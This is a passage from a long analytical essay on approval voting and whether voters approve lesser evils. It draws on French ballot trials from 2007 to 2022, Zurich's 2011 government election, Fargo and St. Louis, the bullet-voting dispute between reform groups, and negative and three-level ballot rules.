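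Some of the rest may be mistakes. Mismatches in the other direction were more common. By the same kind of calculation, participants gave Bayrou, Sarkozy or Royal a 2 about 230 times without approving them. A few may have done so strategically, to avoid helping a rival of their favourite, but people also make mistakes on unfamiliar forms.

However, counting zeros could also miss real lesser-evil approvals, because the graded ballot had its own winner. Anyone who approved B to stop C had the same reason to grade B above C, which meant giving B at least a 1. The ballots most likely to contain lesser-evil approvals are therefore those that gave the same candidate both an approval and a 1.

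#### Approvals with the middle grade

Between 18 and 29 percent of the approvals for the three main candidates came with a grade of 1. Baujard and Igersheim intended this grade to mean "acceptable", and many of these participants presumably used it that way, so it would be wrong to treat them all as reluctant. Approvals with a grade of 0 or 1 made up about 27 percent of the total for the three candidates. The other 73 percent came with the top grade, and the simplest explanation is that the participants liked the candidate.

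Approvals given with less than the top grade of 2 still affected who came first at these polling stations. Before any correction, Bayrou led Sarkozy by 1,340 approvals to 1,216. If only approvals with a 2 had counted, Sarkozy would have led by about 970 to 910. Bayrou's lead came from voters who approved him with a lower grade, whether they saw him as a decent compromise or as the least bad candidate who could win.

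Baujard and Igersheim also measured how often voters approved candidates they had a middling opinion of. They call approving only the candidates one likes best "bonus" behaviour, and approving everyone except the candidates one likes least "malus" behaviour. They report 5,231 bonus ballots and 2,095 malus ballots, and conclude that bonus behaviour seems more common.

These figures must count judgements of individual candidates, because they add up to 7,326 and there were only 2,813 ballots. The published percentages imply about 5,390 middle grades without an approval and about 2,070 with one, which is close to the two reported figures. On that reading, about 29 percent of middle grades came with an approval. Baujard and Igersheim do not give this percentage themselves, but it can be calculated from their counts.

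The rate was about 39 percent for each of the three main candidates and 23 percent for the other nine combined. The five candidates with the most official votes also had the five highest rates. Strategic voters might well have approved a merely acceptable candidate more readily when that candidate had a chance of winning. But a 1 for a famous politician may also have expressed a warmer opinion than a 1 for somebody the participant barely knew, and the trial cannot separate these explanations.

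#### Approving neither of the main rivals

A different calculation suggests that many participants were not trying to influence the main contest. Under the Leader Rule, every voter approves exactly one of the two candidates they expect to lead. Sarkozy and Royal reached the official runoff. Of the 2,813 participants, about 69 percent approved exactly one of them, 8 percent approved both and 23 percent approved neither. The 652 people who approved neither gave up any say between the two on the approval ballot. Those who disliked both could have had a say by approving the lesser evil.

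Participants had polls about the official first round but none about an approval election. Some may have expected Bayrou to be one of the leaders under approval voting, as he turned out to be, and following the rule would then have led to a different ballot. Taking part also had no direct consequence, and Laslier compares the trials to opinion surveys in this respect. A participant who would have approved Royal only to stop Sarkozy had no reason to do so, because the experimental ballot could not affect the election.

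For that reason, the trial probably recorded fewer lesser-evil approvals than a binding election would have. The layout may have lowered the number further, because participants circled names on the same sheet as their grades, and approving someone they had just given a 0 would have looked inconsistent.

### What participants thought of the ballot

Participants in the 2007 trial could fill in a questionnaire right after voting or send it in later, and Baujard and Igersheim received 1,275 responses. When asked whether the principle of approval voting seemed clear, 67 percent of those who answered chose "yes" and 17 percent chose "a little", for a total of 84 percent. The total for the graded ballot was 89 percent. Baujard and Igersheim suggest that people were used to grades from school and sport, and that circling a name in a polling booth felt less natural than marking it with a cross.

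When asked in an open question what they had appreciated about the experiment, 247 of the 626 respondents mentioned that the two new methods let them express more, and 48 mentioned the methods' simplicity. Only 150 people named something they disliked, and half of those objected to the voting methods. At a pilot in a university restaurant in Caen a month earlier, one student had said that being able to approve several candidates helped with a fear of voting. Most of these comments were about both methods together, so they do not show how much of the praise was for approval voting.

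Support for using approval voting in official elections was weaker than the reported 75.1 percent suggests. Baujard and Igersheim describe that figure as the share of participants who thought the method could be used for such elections, but it is a share of 1,554 answers, and participants could name more than one type of election. Of those answers, 387 were "no election". If each came from a different person, about 30 percent of those who returned a questionnaire opposed any official use of approval voting, compared with 17 percent for the graded ballot.

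The answers suggest that people valued being able to mark more than one candidate. None of the reported questions covered why they marked a particular candidate, which is the information most needed to study lesser-evil approvals.

### Macron and Le Pen in 2017

In 2012, researchers tested approval and graded ballots in Saint-Étienne, Strasbourg and Louvigny (Baujard, Gavrel et al., 2012, *Compte-rendu de l'expérimentation des votes par approbation et par note*). Trials in 2012 and 2017 also included negative grades. The 2017 approval data are especially useful because the ballot paper included a question about how participants had just voted in the official election. The data therefore show which candidates each candidate's official voters approved, which the Gy experiment did not.

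The first round took place on 23 April 2017. Polls put four candidates between 18 and 25 percent: the centrist Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen of the National Front, the conservative François Fillon and the left-winger Jean-Luc Mélenchon. The Socialist, Benoît Hamon, had fallen out of contention. In *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, Baujard and Lebon (2020) analysed 3,812 approval ballots from 13 polling stations in Grenoble, Crolles, Strasbourg and Hérouville-Saint-Clair. About half of the voters at those stations took part in the experiment.

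After Baujard and Lebon weighted the ballots to match the official national vote, Macron led with 47.3 percent approval, followed by Mélenchon (40.2 percent), Hamon (37.0), Fillon (31.3) and Le Pen (28.7). Le Pen, who came second in the official vote, was fifth in approval, while Hamon's approval was almost six times his official 6.4 percent. About 22 percent of voters approved only one candidate.

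The table shows how many of each candidate's official voters approved Macron and Le Pen.

| Official vote | Approved Macron | Approved Le Pen |
|---|---|---|
| Macron | 96.8% | 2.1% |
| Le Pen | 21.0% | 98.3% |
| Fillon | 48.8% | 23.0% |
| Mélenchon | 22.5% | 3.2% |
| Hamon | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| Dupont-Aignan (right, anti-EU) | 35.5% | 30.8% |

Macron drew approvals from every camp. Slightly more than half of his estimated national approvals came from people who had voted for another candidate, compared with about 27 percent of Le Pen's. Her approvals from other candidates' voters came mostly from the right. There was little overlap between the two candidates' support, though 21 percent of Le Pen's voters approved Macron, while hardly any of his approved her. The 21 percent figure is less reliable than it looks because it represents about 37 people in a sample with only about 176 Le Pen voters.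 Baujard and Lebon had to give those voters more than four times their original weight to match her national vote.

Baujard and Lebon read approvals as a record of which candidates voters "would be happy to see win", and infer that Macron had genuine, broad support. This reading does not allow for lesser-evil approvals. Le Pen had a good chance of reaching the runoff, and a Fillon or Hamon supporter could have approved Macron only because they feared her.

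However, two results suggest that defensive approvals were not the main source of Macron's support. Hamon received the most approvals from other candidates' voters, with 32.9 percent to Macron's 31.6, although nobody expected Hamon to be in a position to stop anyone. And among Mélenchon's voters, who almost never approved Le Pen, 65 percent approved Hamon but only 22 percent approved Macron. If they had mainly wanted to block Le Pen or Fillon, they would have had more reason to add Macron, who was among the front-runners, but they seem to have added the candidate they liked better.

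The same ballots allow a rough check on the model behind the 2002 estimates, which assumes that nobody votes officially for a candidate they do not approve. This was nearly true for Macron, Le Pen, Mélenchon and Hamon, since 97 or 98 percent of their voters approved them. But 8 percent of Fillon's voters did not approve him. Fillon had become involved in financial scandals during the campaign, and some of these people may have voted for him officially as a lesser evil but not approved him on the experimental ballot, which did not count. There were only about 34 of them, so mistakes could explain a good part of this result.

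*Not-so-strategic voters* (Baujard and Lebon 2022) uses the 2017 experiment to study strategic voting more directly. Baujard and Lebon found that insincere strategic votes made up less than 7 percent of the votes cast. When people had to choose between expressing their opinion and having any influence on the result, they were twice as likely to choose expression. Under approval voting, people don't have to abandon a favourite, but voters who care this much about expression may also be unwilling to approve someone they dislike.

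#### Ballots with gaps

Many of the 2017 ballots look insincere at first sight. Baujard and Lebon ordered the candidates to best fit the approvals, placing candidates close together if the same people tended to approve them. The result was very close to the usual left-right order. Yet 43 percent of the ballots with more than one approval had a gap, meaning the voter approved candidates on either side of someone they left out. *What approval voting reveals about the preferences of French voters* reports that such gaps were also widespread in the 2012 data, and much more frequent among men than women.

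If every voter liked candidates less the further those candidates stood from the voter's favourite point on that line, each of these ballots would be insincere, because the voter would prefer the omitted candidate to at least one they approved. But the voters probably had other priorities. Baujard and Lebon found the most gaps among supporters of populist and protest candidates, and suggest that these voters wanted radical change from any direction. A person who ranks Mélenchon first, Le Pen second and Macron last can sincerely approve the first two. An unusual combination of approvals is therefore no better evidence of strategic voting than the joint approvals of Chirac and Le Pen in Gy.

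### Strasbourg and a national survey, 2022

The contrast between approving a candidate and voting for one as a lesser evil was sharper in the 2022 election. *Voter Autrement 2022, Protocole In Situ Strasbourg* (Igersheim 2022) reports a trial at two Strasbourg polling stations on 10 April, the day of the first round. Participants were instructed to fill in a square for each candidate they wished to support or vote for. Of the 864 people in the final sample, 544 approved Mélenchon, 393 the Green candidate Yannick Jadot, 326 Macron and 89 Marine Le Pen. Mélenchon was far more popular at these stations than nationally, winning 42 percent of the official vote there compared with 22 percent across the country.

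In the trial, 38 percent of participants approved of Macron. In the runoff against Le Pen two weeks later, he won 80 percent of the vote at the same two polling stations. Most of the difference must come from people who preferred him to Le Pen but had not approved of him. The comparison is imperfect because only about half of the first-round voters joined the trial and some voters probably stayed home for the runoff. But even if a quarter of the participants had not voted in the runoff, Macron would have needed votes from about 60 percent of all participants to win 80 percent of those who voted.

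Voters who followed the Leader Rule would have behaved differently. Macron and Le Pen took the top two places nationally in the first round. Under the rule, anyone who expected that result and preferred Macron to Le Pen would have approved him, which would have put his approval close to his runoff share. Mélenchon finished only about a point behind Le Pen, so some of his supporters may have expected him to be in the top two, in which case following the rule would have meant not approving Macron. Others may have seen no point in approving a candidate they disliked on a ballot without consequences.

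Many voters had defensive motives when the vote counted. According to Ipsos' *Presidential election in France*, 42 percent of Macron's runoff voters nationwide said they had voted mainly to block Le Pen, and 46 percent of Le Pen's voters said the same about Macron. Among people who had backed Mélenchon or Jadot in the first round, a majority of those who voted in the runoff did so to keep one of the candidates out. A runoff is a much simpler decision than an approval ballot, because it offers only two names and the voter's favourite has already been eliminated. Still, these figures show that many French voters will vote for a lesser evil under some conditions, and the Strasbourg approval ballots showed little of that willingness.

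The Strasbourg participants did not strongly favour any one method. Among those who tried approval voting and a graded ballot, 26 percent preferred approval voting, 25.5 percent preferred the graded ballot and 26 percent liked both. The official rule was preferred by 14 percent, and 8.5 percent liked neither of the new methods.

Researchers also surveyed a representative national sample online in the ten days before the first round. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2025), in *2022 French Presidential Election*, conclude that Macron would have won under approval voting, as he did under the official rule. They also found that two of the three alternative methods they tested produced rankings close to the official one, unlike in the earlier trials. Approval voting's tendency to rank Le Pen's party lower and centrists higher, which was clear in 2002 and 2007, may therefore depend on the candidates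 and public opinion in a given year.

The survey also collected the information that the 2007 ballot lacked. As Lebon, Baujard and colleagues explain in *Dataset Description*, its 1,972 participants cast approval votes and separately gave their "sincere" opinion of each candidate on a scale from 0 to 20. The opinion score could not help elect anyone, so participants had no reason to raise a lesser evil's score to stop someone worse. The data also record a missing opinion separately from a 0, so analysts can tell ignorance from dislike. The researchers released the full dataset, *Voter Autrement 2022*, in May 2026, and anyone can now use it to count how often people approved a candidate they rated near the bottom of the scale.

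## Elections in which approval ballots decided the result

Voters in the Swiss canton of Zurich, unlike those in the French trials, can keep a feared candidate out of office by marking a disliked one. They elect the canton's seven-member government in a single contest. Each voter may mark up to seven names, and the seven candidates with the most votes win seats.

### Zurich, 2011

Nine registered candidates stood on 3 April 2011. Mario Fehr, a Social Democrat, came first with 137,035 votes. Martin Graf, a Green, took the last seat with 120,815, and Hans Hollenstein, a Christian Democrat, missed it by 2,328 votes. Maja Ingold of the small Evangelical People's Party came ninth with 68,996.

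The Leader Rule covers elections for one seat, and Laslier and Van der Straeten (2016) extended it to elections for several seats in *Strategic Voting in Multi-Winner Elections with Approval Balloting*. The two candidates who matter most are the weakest expected winner, here Graf, and the strongest expected loser, here Hollenstein. Under their rule, a voter approves an expected winner only if they prefer that candidate to Hollenstein, and an expected loser only if they prefer that candidate to Graf. With a single seat, the two candidates are the leader and the runner-up.

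As under the Leader Rule, the voter compares each candidate with the rival that candidate is most likely to tie with, which is the tie that requires the fewest recording errors. A tie between Graf and Hollenstein requires 2,328 errors. Fehr can lose his seat only by falling to Hollenstein's level, which requires 18,548 errors, and Ingold can win a seat only by catching Graf, which requires 51,819.

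The best ballot can be insincere because expected winners and expected losers are compared with different rivals. Suppose a voter ranks Graf first, then Ingold, Fehr and Hollenstein. The voter should approve Fehr as a lesser evil, to keep Hollenstein out, but should not approve Ingold, who could only take Graf's seat. This ballot is insincere because it approves Fehr but not Ingold, whom the voter prefers to Fehr. In Zurich, the rule prescribed a sincere ballot for about 90 percent of the voters studied.

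Because each voter had only seven marks, a voter who might run out should decide first on the candidates closest to a tie. In 2011 the limit could affect only Ingold, the last in that order, but a tighter limit can do serious harm. Laslier and Van der Straeten describe an election for two seats in which 85 voters have two marks each and nearly all of them are using both on the existing contenders. A newcomer whom everybody likes best may still get no more than 10 votes, because nobody wants to take a mark away from a contest that looks close. A limit therefore brings back the main drawback of plurality voting.

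#### Strategy against liking

Van der Straeten, Lachat and Laslier tested the rule in *Strategic Voting in Multiwinner Elections with Approval Balloting*, using an online survey taken around the election. Respondents reported how they had voted and rated how much they liked each candidate from 0 to 10. The analysis covers 4,518 decisions to mark or not mark a name, made by the 502 voters who rated all nine candidates. These voters were not asked what result they expected, so the test assumes that they foresaw the actual one.

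The alternative was a sincere model, in which people mark every candidate they like enough. Van der Straeten and colleagues tried three fixed cut-offs on the rating scale and a fourth set at each voter's average rating.

| Voter's ratings | Strategic rule | Sincere cut-off of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Markus Kägi 2, Hollenstein 1 | Approve Kägi | Leave Kägi off |
| Regine Aeppli 7, Hollenstein 8 | Leave Aeppli off | Approve Aeppli |

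Kägi and Aeppli were both expected winners, so the rule compares each with Hollenstein. In the first row, it prescribes approving a lesser evil, which the sincere model rules out.

The sincere models did better.

| | Decisions predicted correctly | Ballots with one mark | Ballots with seven marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | | 6.9% | 22.9% |
| Strategic rule | 69% | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Cut-off of 4.5 | 79% | 2.2% | 15.3% |
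| Cut-off of 5 | 80% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Cut-off of 5.5 | 81% | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Voter's own average | 81% | 0.8% | 6.3% |

These voters marked a little under half of the names, so predicting no marks at all would have been right about 51 percent of the time. The strategic rule did clearly better than that, but it got all nine decisions right on only 6.5 percent of ballots. How much voters liked each candidate predicted their marks better than the rule did.

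The comparison is not entirely fair to the strategic rule. Van der Straeten and colleagues point out that the cut-offs are ad hoc, and that some people may have chosen ratings to match their votes, giving more than 5 to the candidates they had marked. About half of those interviewed before the election had already voted by post. The rule was also at a disadvantage when a voter gave a candidate and that candidate's main rival the same score, because the analysis then split the prediction evenly and half of it was always wrong.

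Voters may also have expected a different result. A poll on 22 March had put Hollenstein second and Kägi, of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, eighth. When Van der Straeten and colleagues used the poll in place of the result, the rule's accuracy hardly changed, at 68 percent, but the number of marks it prescribed rose from 4.2 per ballot to 4.9. Kägi was less popular in the sample than Hollenstein, so more voters had reason to approve other candidates to keep Kägi out. The actual average was 4.4, so if voters believed the poll, they cast fewer defensive approvals than the rule prescribed.

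Ingold's result supports the same conclusion. Only 36 percent of the voters who should have approved her under the rule did so, the lowest figure for any candidate. Those voters include everyone who preferred her to Graf, even right-wing voters who liked neither, and many of the latter seem to have left her off. She had no real chance of a seat, so leaving her off did them no harm, and it is weak evidence of how they would have treated a lesser evil who could win.

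Laslier and Van der Straeten suggested a different explanation for the many full ballots: about a tenth of the electorate marks seven names simply because there are seven seats. That may be true of some voters, but the cut-off of 5 predicts nearly as many full ballots without that assumption.

Zurich's election was unusual because nine candidates were running for seven seats and eight of the nine were close together. Most voters there could help several people they liked without giving up much. The published figures also do not separate out the most relevant decisions, where a voter had a strategic reason to mark somebody they rated below 5.

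### Fargo, 2018 to 2026

Fargo, the largest city in North Dakota, adopted approval voting by ballot initiative in 2018. According to the Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system* (2025), the change followed elections in which candidates won commission seats with small shares of the vote. The city used approval voting to elect its mayor and four commissioners.

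Gall (2025), in *Fargo's odd voting system banned by North Dakota Legislature*, reports that Fargo held three elections under approval voting, and that winners received about 17 percent of the vote in 2018 and about 45 percent support in 2024. The rise is weak evidence that the later winners were more popular, because a candidate's percentage tends to go up when voters can mark more names, even if nobody changes their opinion. The first figure may also be a percentage of votes and the second a percentage of voters. If each voter casts two votes in a race for two seats, a candidate named by 34 percent of voters has 17 percent of the votes.

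No one can tell from the winners' percentages how many people cast bullet votes or lesser-evil approvals. The several-winner rule applies in a race for two seats, so a defensive voter in Fargo had to think about who would come second and third.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) bans approval voting and ranked-choice voting in elections for local, state and federal office, and voids any city or county ordinance that conflicts with the ban, including those adopted under home rule. The House passed it by 75 votes to 16 and the Senate by 38 to 8. Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Reform Fargo, a group that campaigned for approval voting and called the law "a ban on local control of elections".

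Neither side in the legislature relied on evidence about how people filled in their ballots. The Kiowa County Press reported that Michael Howe, the secretary of state, supported the ban but testified that Fargo's use of approval voting had caused no problems. Some lawmakers wanted one method for the whole state, while opponents of the ban appealed to local choice. In testimony published by the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025), one resident said she was one of the 30,092 people who had voted for the system and that the city had used it successfully. Her testimony shows that a supporter was satisfied with the system, but it doesn't show voters' motives.

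Fargo next elected a mayor on 9 June 2026, when the 2025 law barred the city from using approval ballots. Voters chose Josh Boschee as mayor and Nikkie Gullickson and Chad Peterson as commissioners (Nelson 2026, *June 9 City of Fargo election results are certified*).

### St. Louis and its runoff

St. Louis, Missouri, adopted approval voting in November 2020, but only for the first of two rounds. In March, voters mark as many candidates as they like, with no party labels on the ballot. The two candidates with the most approvals then compete in April, when each voter has one vote. Unlike Fargo, St. Louis can still use approval voting under state law. A constitutional amendment that Missouri voters passed in November 2024 bans ranked-choice voting but exempts nonpartisan city elections that already had a preliminary round from which more than one candidate advances. St. Louis used approval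 voting again in March 2025.

The two contests for mayor went as follows, with approvals as rounded shares of voters.

| | March approvals | April runoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Tishaura Jones 57%, Cara Spencer 46%, Lewis Reed 39%, Andrew Jones 14% | Tishaura Jones 52%, Spencer 48% |
| 2025 | Spencer 68%, Tishaura Jones 33%, Michael Butler 25%, Andrew Jones 14% | Spencer 64%, Tishaura Jones 36% |

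The approval totals limit the possible share of bullet votes. In 2021 approvals added up to 156 percent, or about 1.56 per voter. Excluding blank ballots and voters who approved all four candidates, everyone who did not bullet vote approved one or two extra candidates, so between 44 and 72 percent of ballots were bullet votes. In 2025 voters averaged about 1.4 approvals, which gives a range of 60 to 80 percent.

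An approval in the first round in March can only help decide which two candidates advance to the runoff. In 2021 the close contest was between Spencer and Reed for second place. Their approval rates add up to 85 percent, so at least 15 percent of voters approved neither and did not influence that contest. In 2025 at least 42 percent approved neither Tishaura Jones nor Butler. Many of them must have been Spencer supporters, who may have thought she would beat either opponent or may not have cared which one she faced.

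#### Choosing a pair

For a voter who likes A, dislikes B and fears C, the second round removes some of the pressure to approve B. When only three candidates stand, two advance, so C would have to face A or B. The voter can approve only A in March and, if B and C advance, vote for B in April. With four or more candidates, this protection can fail because C might face another candidate the voter dislikes.

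But the runoff also makes the first-round decision harder, because the voter has to compare pairs of candidates, and the value of each pair depends on who is likely to win in April. Suppose a voter rates A at 10, B at 3 and C at 0. C is sure to advance, and A and B are competing for the second place. A would have a 20 percent chance of beating C in the runoff, and B would have a 90 percent chance. A runoff between A and C is then worth 2 to this voter on average, and one between B and C is worth 2.7, so the voter should mark B and leave A off.

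The runoff can therefore force a voter to desert a favourite, which a single round of approval voting never does.

The voter has the opposite incentive when A is sure to advance to the runoff. Suppose the voter values a win by A at 10, by B at 3 and by C at 0, and A has a 40 percent chance of beating B and a 70 percent chance of beating C. A runoff against B is then worth 5.8 to the voter and one against C is worth 7, so the voter should approve C, the candidate they fear most, to give A the easier opponent. If A's chance against C were only 50 percent, that runoff would be worth 5, and the voter should approve B instead.

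Merrill and Nagel anticipated this difficulty in 1987. They found that some features of multistage procedures encourage voters to depart from purely sincere approval ballots, and sometimes to cast strictly insincere ones. Certain threshold rules made bullet voting especially likely, and belonging to a coalition gave voters another reason to approve fewer candidates. Merrill and Nagel still preferred approval ballots to single-vote plurality when one round decides the winner, but they urged caution about adding stages.

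Few voters are likely to work through such calculations. In the Paris laboratory elections, Van der Straeten and colleagues found that rational-choice theory explained votes poorly in two-round elections, where people relied on rules of thumb. Those elections used single votes in the first round, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that St. Louis voters are more likely to mark the candidates they would like to see in April than to pick an opponent for their favourite.

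### The dispute over bullet votes

FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, predicts that candidates will urge supporters to mark only one name and that approval voting will turn into plurality voting. It relies heavily on the examples of two organisations that tried approval voting and gave it up.

#### Dartmouth College

Dartmouth's alumni used approval voting to fill seats on the college's board of trustees until 2009. The alumni association nominated several candidates for a seat, and critics of the college's leadership began nominating one by petition. The petition candidates won a series of upsets. In 2009 alumni voted 81 to 19 percent to drop approval voting, and in 2010 a petition candidate who ran against a single official nominee lost 70 to 30 percent.

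FairVote attributes the upsets to petition supporters voting more strategically than other alumni. It says that many petition supporters approved only the petition candidate, while other alumni read the candidates' biographies and gave that candidate some of their spare approvals. The student newspaper, which FairVote quotes, argued instead that the majority approved too few candidates. It said alumni failed "to take advantage of the approval voting process", so the three official candidates split the majority's vote.

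Both could be partly true, but FairVote offers no count of bullet votes in the trustee elections. The 2010 result does not settle the matter, because the reform replaced the approval ballot and also reduced the number of official candidates. A petition candidate would have found it harder to beat one opponent than three under almost any rule that allows a majority to split.

Under approval voting, the best strategy for alumni who mainly wanted to stop the petition candidate was to approve all three official nominees, including any they disliked. If the newspaper was right, the petition candidate won because too few of them cast these lesser-evil approvals, as in the worst outcome of the Burr dilemma.

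FairVote reports that 1,665 voters in a 2011 student election marked only 96 approvals beyond their first, so at least 94 percent named only one candidate. The winner had 41.5 percent and the runner-up 38.6 percent. But the ballot listed only one candidate, and everyone else ran as a write-in. A student who wanted to approve two people had to write in at least one name, which would discourage second marks whether or not anyone was voting strategically. Students were also using the rule for the first time, and by FairVote's own account a committee had introduced it without any campus debate.

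#### Engineers and earlier elections

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association with more than 400,000 members, adopted approval voting in 1987 and abandoned it in 2002. FairVote, citing the institute's newsletter, reports that about 80 percent of members were voting for only one candidate. FairVote describes this as tactical voting that gave some members an advantage over others.

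The percentage alone cannot support that reading. When only two candidates stand, marking both has the same effect as marking neither, so every useful ballot is a bullet vote. With more candidates, members of a professional society may know only one of them. And if 20 percent of voters approve a second candidate, their extra approvals can still change the result of a close race.

FairVote could make a better argument from Bucklin voting, which several American states and cities used in the early twentieth century. Voters ranked candidates, and if nobody had a majority of first choices, officials added the second choices at full value, so a voter's second choice could help defeat their first. In 16 statewide primary races in Alabama between 1916 and 1930, an average of 87 percent of voters named only one candidate. In Oakland's 2010 mayoral election, which used a ranked system where a second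 choice cannot hurt the first, more than 85 percent of voters ranked at least two candidates.

The contrast fits the idea that people withhold a second choice when it might do harm. But it is between different places about 80 years apart, and it does not show what the Alabama voters were thinking. The pattern was also not universal. In Grand Junction, Colorado, in 1909, a candidate who placed third in first choices, with 20 percent, won because of lower-ranked choices. FairVote infers that voters were tactical there too, with supporters of the two front-runners refusing to rank each other's candidate.

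#### The reply from approval voting's supporters

The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, answers the general argument but does not address the Dartmouth and IEEE cases. In *Majority Criterion*, it considers a voter who rates three candidates, Classy at 10, Better at 6 and Awful at 0, and works out the voter's best ballot in four polling scenarios.

| Classy | Better | Awful | Recommended ballot |
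|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 50% | Classy and Better |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Classy and Better |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | Classy only |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | Classy, with Better optional |

The Center concludes that approval voting does not turn into plurality voting, because a bullet vote often makes no strategic sense. This reasoning about incentives is correct, and the laboratory experiments support it. But the examples illustrate how voters should vote and are not evidence of how people have voted in contested elections.

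The ratings also make the choice easier than it is for a voter with a true lesser evil. Better's rating of 6 is above the midpoint between the other two. If the voter rated Better at 3, the recommendation for a three-way tie would change to marking only Classy. The Center for Election Science partly concedes this, saying that a voter who finds Better and Awful about equally unlikable has more reason to mark Classy alone.

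Its claim that bullet votes are cast in a way "that's not damaging to the outcome" is too strong. In the Burr dilemma, two allied camps can elect the candidate they both like least if both cast bullet votes.

The two organisations agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. FairVote accepts that supporters of one major candidate might approve a centrist if that were the only way to defeat the other, and the Center accepts that voters should drop a second choice who threatens their favourite. They disagree about how often each situation arises and how voters respond, neither of which can be determined by counting bullet votes.

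#### Three reasons for the same ballot

Consider three voters who each mark only A.

| Ratings of A, B and C | Expected leaders | Reason for marking only A |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | Any two | B and C are equally bad, so no other ballot is useful |
| 10, 6, 0 | A and B | B is acceptable but is A's main rival |
| 10, 3, 0 | B and C | The voter will not endorse B, even to stop C |

Only the second voter fits FairVote's account. The first is sincere and has nothing to be strategic about. The third has a good strategic reason to approve B but refuses, which is the reverse of tactical voting. A voter who cared only about the result would need to cast different ballots in the second and third cases, yet these two voters cast identical ones. Other people may mark one name because they have not heard of the rest or do not realise they can mark more.

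To separate these voters, researchers need to know how each person rates the candidates and which candidates that person expects to be in contention. The Zurich survey recorded the ratings, but researchers had to assume the expectations, and election totals include neither. In St. Louis, approvals per voter fell between 2021 and 2025. The drop could mean that voters were learning to bullet vote, or equally that more people in 2025 had found one candidate they wanted and saw no serious threat to her.

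## Ballots that let voters reject a candidate

A voter who rates A at 10, B at 3 and C at 0 may refuse to approve B, even when only B can beat C, because approval looks like an endorsement. Some reformers would let this voter mark "no" beside C instead.

### One vote, for or against

Under negative voting, each voter casts a single vote, which either adds a point to one candidate's total or subtracts a point from it. Electowiki's *Negative vote* describes such a proposal by Boehm, who wanted people to be able to vote against a candidate like Wintergreen, a fictional president and crook. Steven Brams analysed the idea for three-candidate elections. He then heard about approval voting from Weber, compared the two systems and became an advocate of approval voting.

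With three candidates, a vote against C has the same effect as approving A and B, so a rule that lets each voter vote for or against one candidate gives the same winner as approval voting if voters cast matching ballots. Suppose 35 percent of voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 20 percent rank them B, A, C, and 45 percent rank them C, B, A. If A's supporters vote to stop C and everyone else backs only their favourite, B wins under both rules.

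| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting: A's supporters approve A and B | 35 | 55 | 45 |
| Negative voting: A's supporters vote against C | 0 | 20 | 10 |

B beats C by 10 points and A by 20 under both rules, but B appears to have majority support only under approval voting. Under negative voting, all of B's 20 points come from B's own supporters. If officials publish the votes for and against separately, the results also show that 35 percent of voters voted against C.

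This addresses the complaint about endorsing B, but A's supporters have used their only vote against C, so A's total is zero and the result doesn't show that A was anybody's favourite. These voters also have no more say between A and B than if they had approved both.

With four candidates, negative voting offers fewer choices than approval voting. A voter who ranks the candidates A, B, C, D can vote for A, which has the same effect as approving A alone, or against D, which has the same effect as approving A, B and C. No negative vote matches approving just A and B, so this voter cannot help both A and B against both C and D.

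A "none of the above" option helps this voter even less. It lets people reject all the candidates, but anyone who chooses it gives up their say between B and C. *Voting and expressing dissatisfaction* (Laruelle, 2018) lists Nevada, Russia (1993 to 2006) and India (since 2013) as places that have offered the option.

### Splitting the vote with a middle grade

A three-level ballot lets the voter both support A and reject C. In *On combining approval with disapproval voting*, Felsenthal (1989) studied a rule that lets voters vote for, vote against or abstain on each candidate and elects the one with the highest net total. Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, recommended the same rule for general elections, with grades of +1, 0 and −1. Adding one point to every grade turns the scale into 2, 1 and 0 without changing the gaps between grades, so the two scales are mathematically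 equivalent.

The voter in the example can now give A +1, B 0 and C −1. This matches their opinions much better than either approval ballot does. It also helps A against B and B against C, though only half as much as the scale allows in each case.

| Grade for B | Say between A and B | Say between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Full | None |
| 0 | Half | Half |
| +1 | None | Full |

Splitting the vote looks like a sensible hedge for someone who doesn't know which contest will be close. In a large electorate, however, it has no instrumental advantage. As with an approval, the voter's expected gain from raising B's grade by one point is proportional to

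*p*(BC) × [*u*(B) − *u*(C)] − *p*(AB) × [*u*(A) − *u*(B)]

These are the two sides of the condition for approving B under approval voting, with one subtracted from the other. The result is the same for the step from −1 to 0 as for the step from 0 to +1, so the second step does as much good or harm as the first.

The table applies this to the voter who rates the candidates 10, 3 and 0, using two earlier sets of probabilities for which pair will be in a close race. It shows expected gains relative to giving B the lowest grade.

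| Chance of B against C | Chance of A against B | B at −1 | B at 0 | B at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 70% | 10% | 0 | +1.4 | +2.8 |

The middle grade is never the single best choice in either row. It ties for best only when the gain from each step is exactly zero, which makes all three grades equally good.

The two steps have equal value because a large electorate makes all narrow margins about equally likely. If the other voters leave A and B tied, grading A +1 and B 0 is enough to elect A. If they leave A one point behind B, the same grades only produce a tie, while giving B −1 would elect A. A voter who gives B the middle grade therefore elects A in some of the close races where the lowest grade would, but not in others that are just as likely.

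This reasoning can fail in a small committee. If a member somehow knows that the others' votes will leave either A tied with B or B tied with C, but not which, only the ballot +1, 0, −1 would break both ties the right way.

Felsenthal went further and concluded that no voter in a decisive position would abstain on any candidate. Alcantud and Laruelle (2016), in *Dis&approval voting*, call this conclusion controversial and say he reasoned that abstention is a dominated strategy. The committee example contradicts that reasoning in the usual sense of "dominated", because every other ballot does worse there than the one with an abstention. The claim is sounder as a rule for large elections, where abstaining on a candidate is almost never the best choice.

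Felsenthal also found that approval voting and the combined rule elect the same candidate if everyone follows their best strategy. When nobody abstains, a candidate with *v* votes in favour from *n* voters has *n* − *v* against, for a net total of 2*v* − *n*. With 100 voters, approval totals of 55, 45 and 35 become +10, −10 and −30, which keeps the candidates in the same order.

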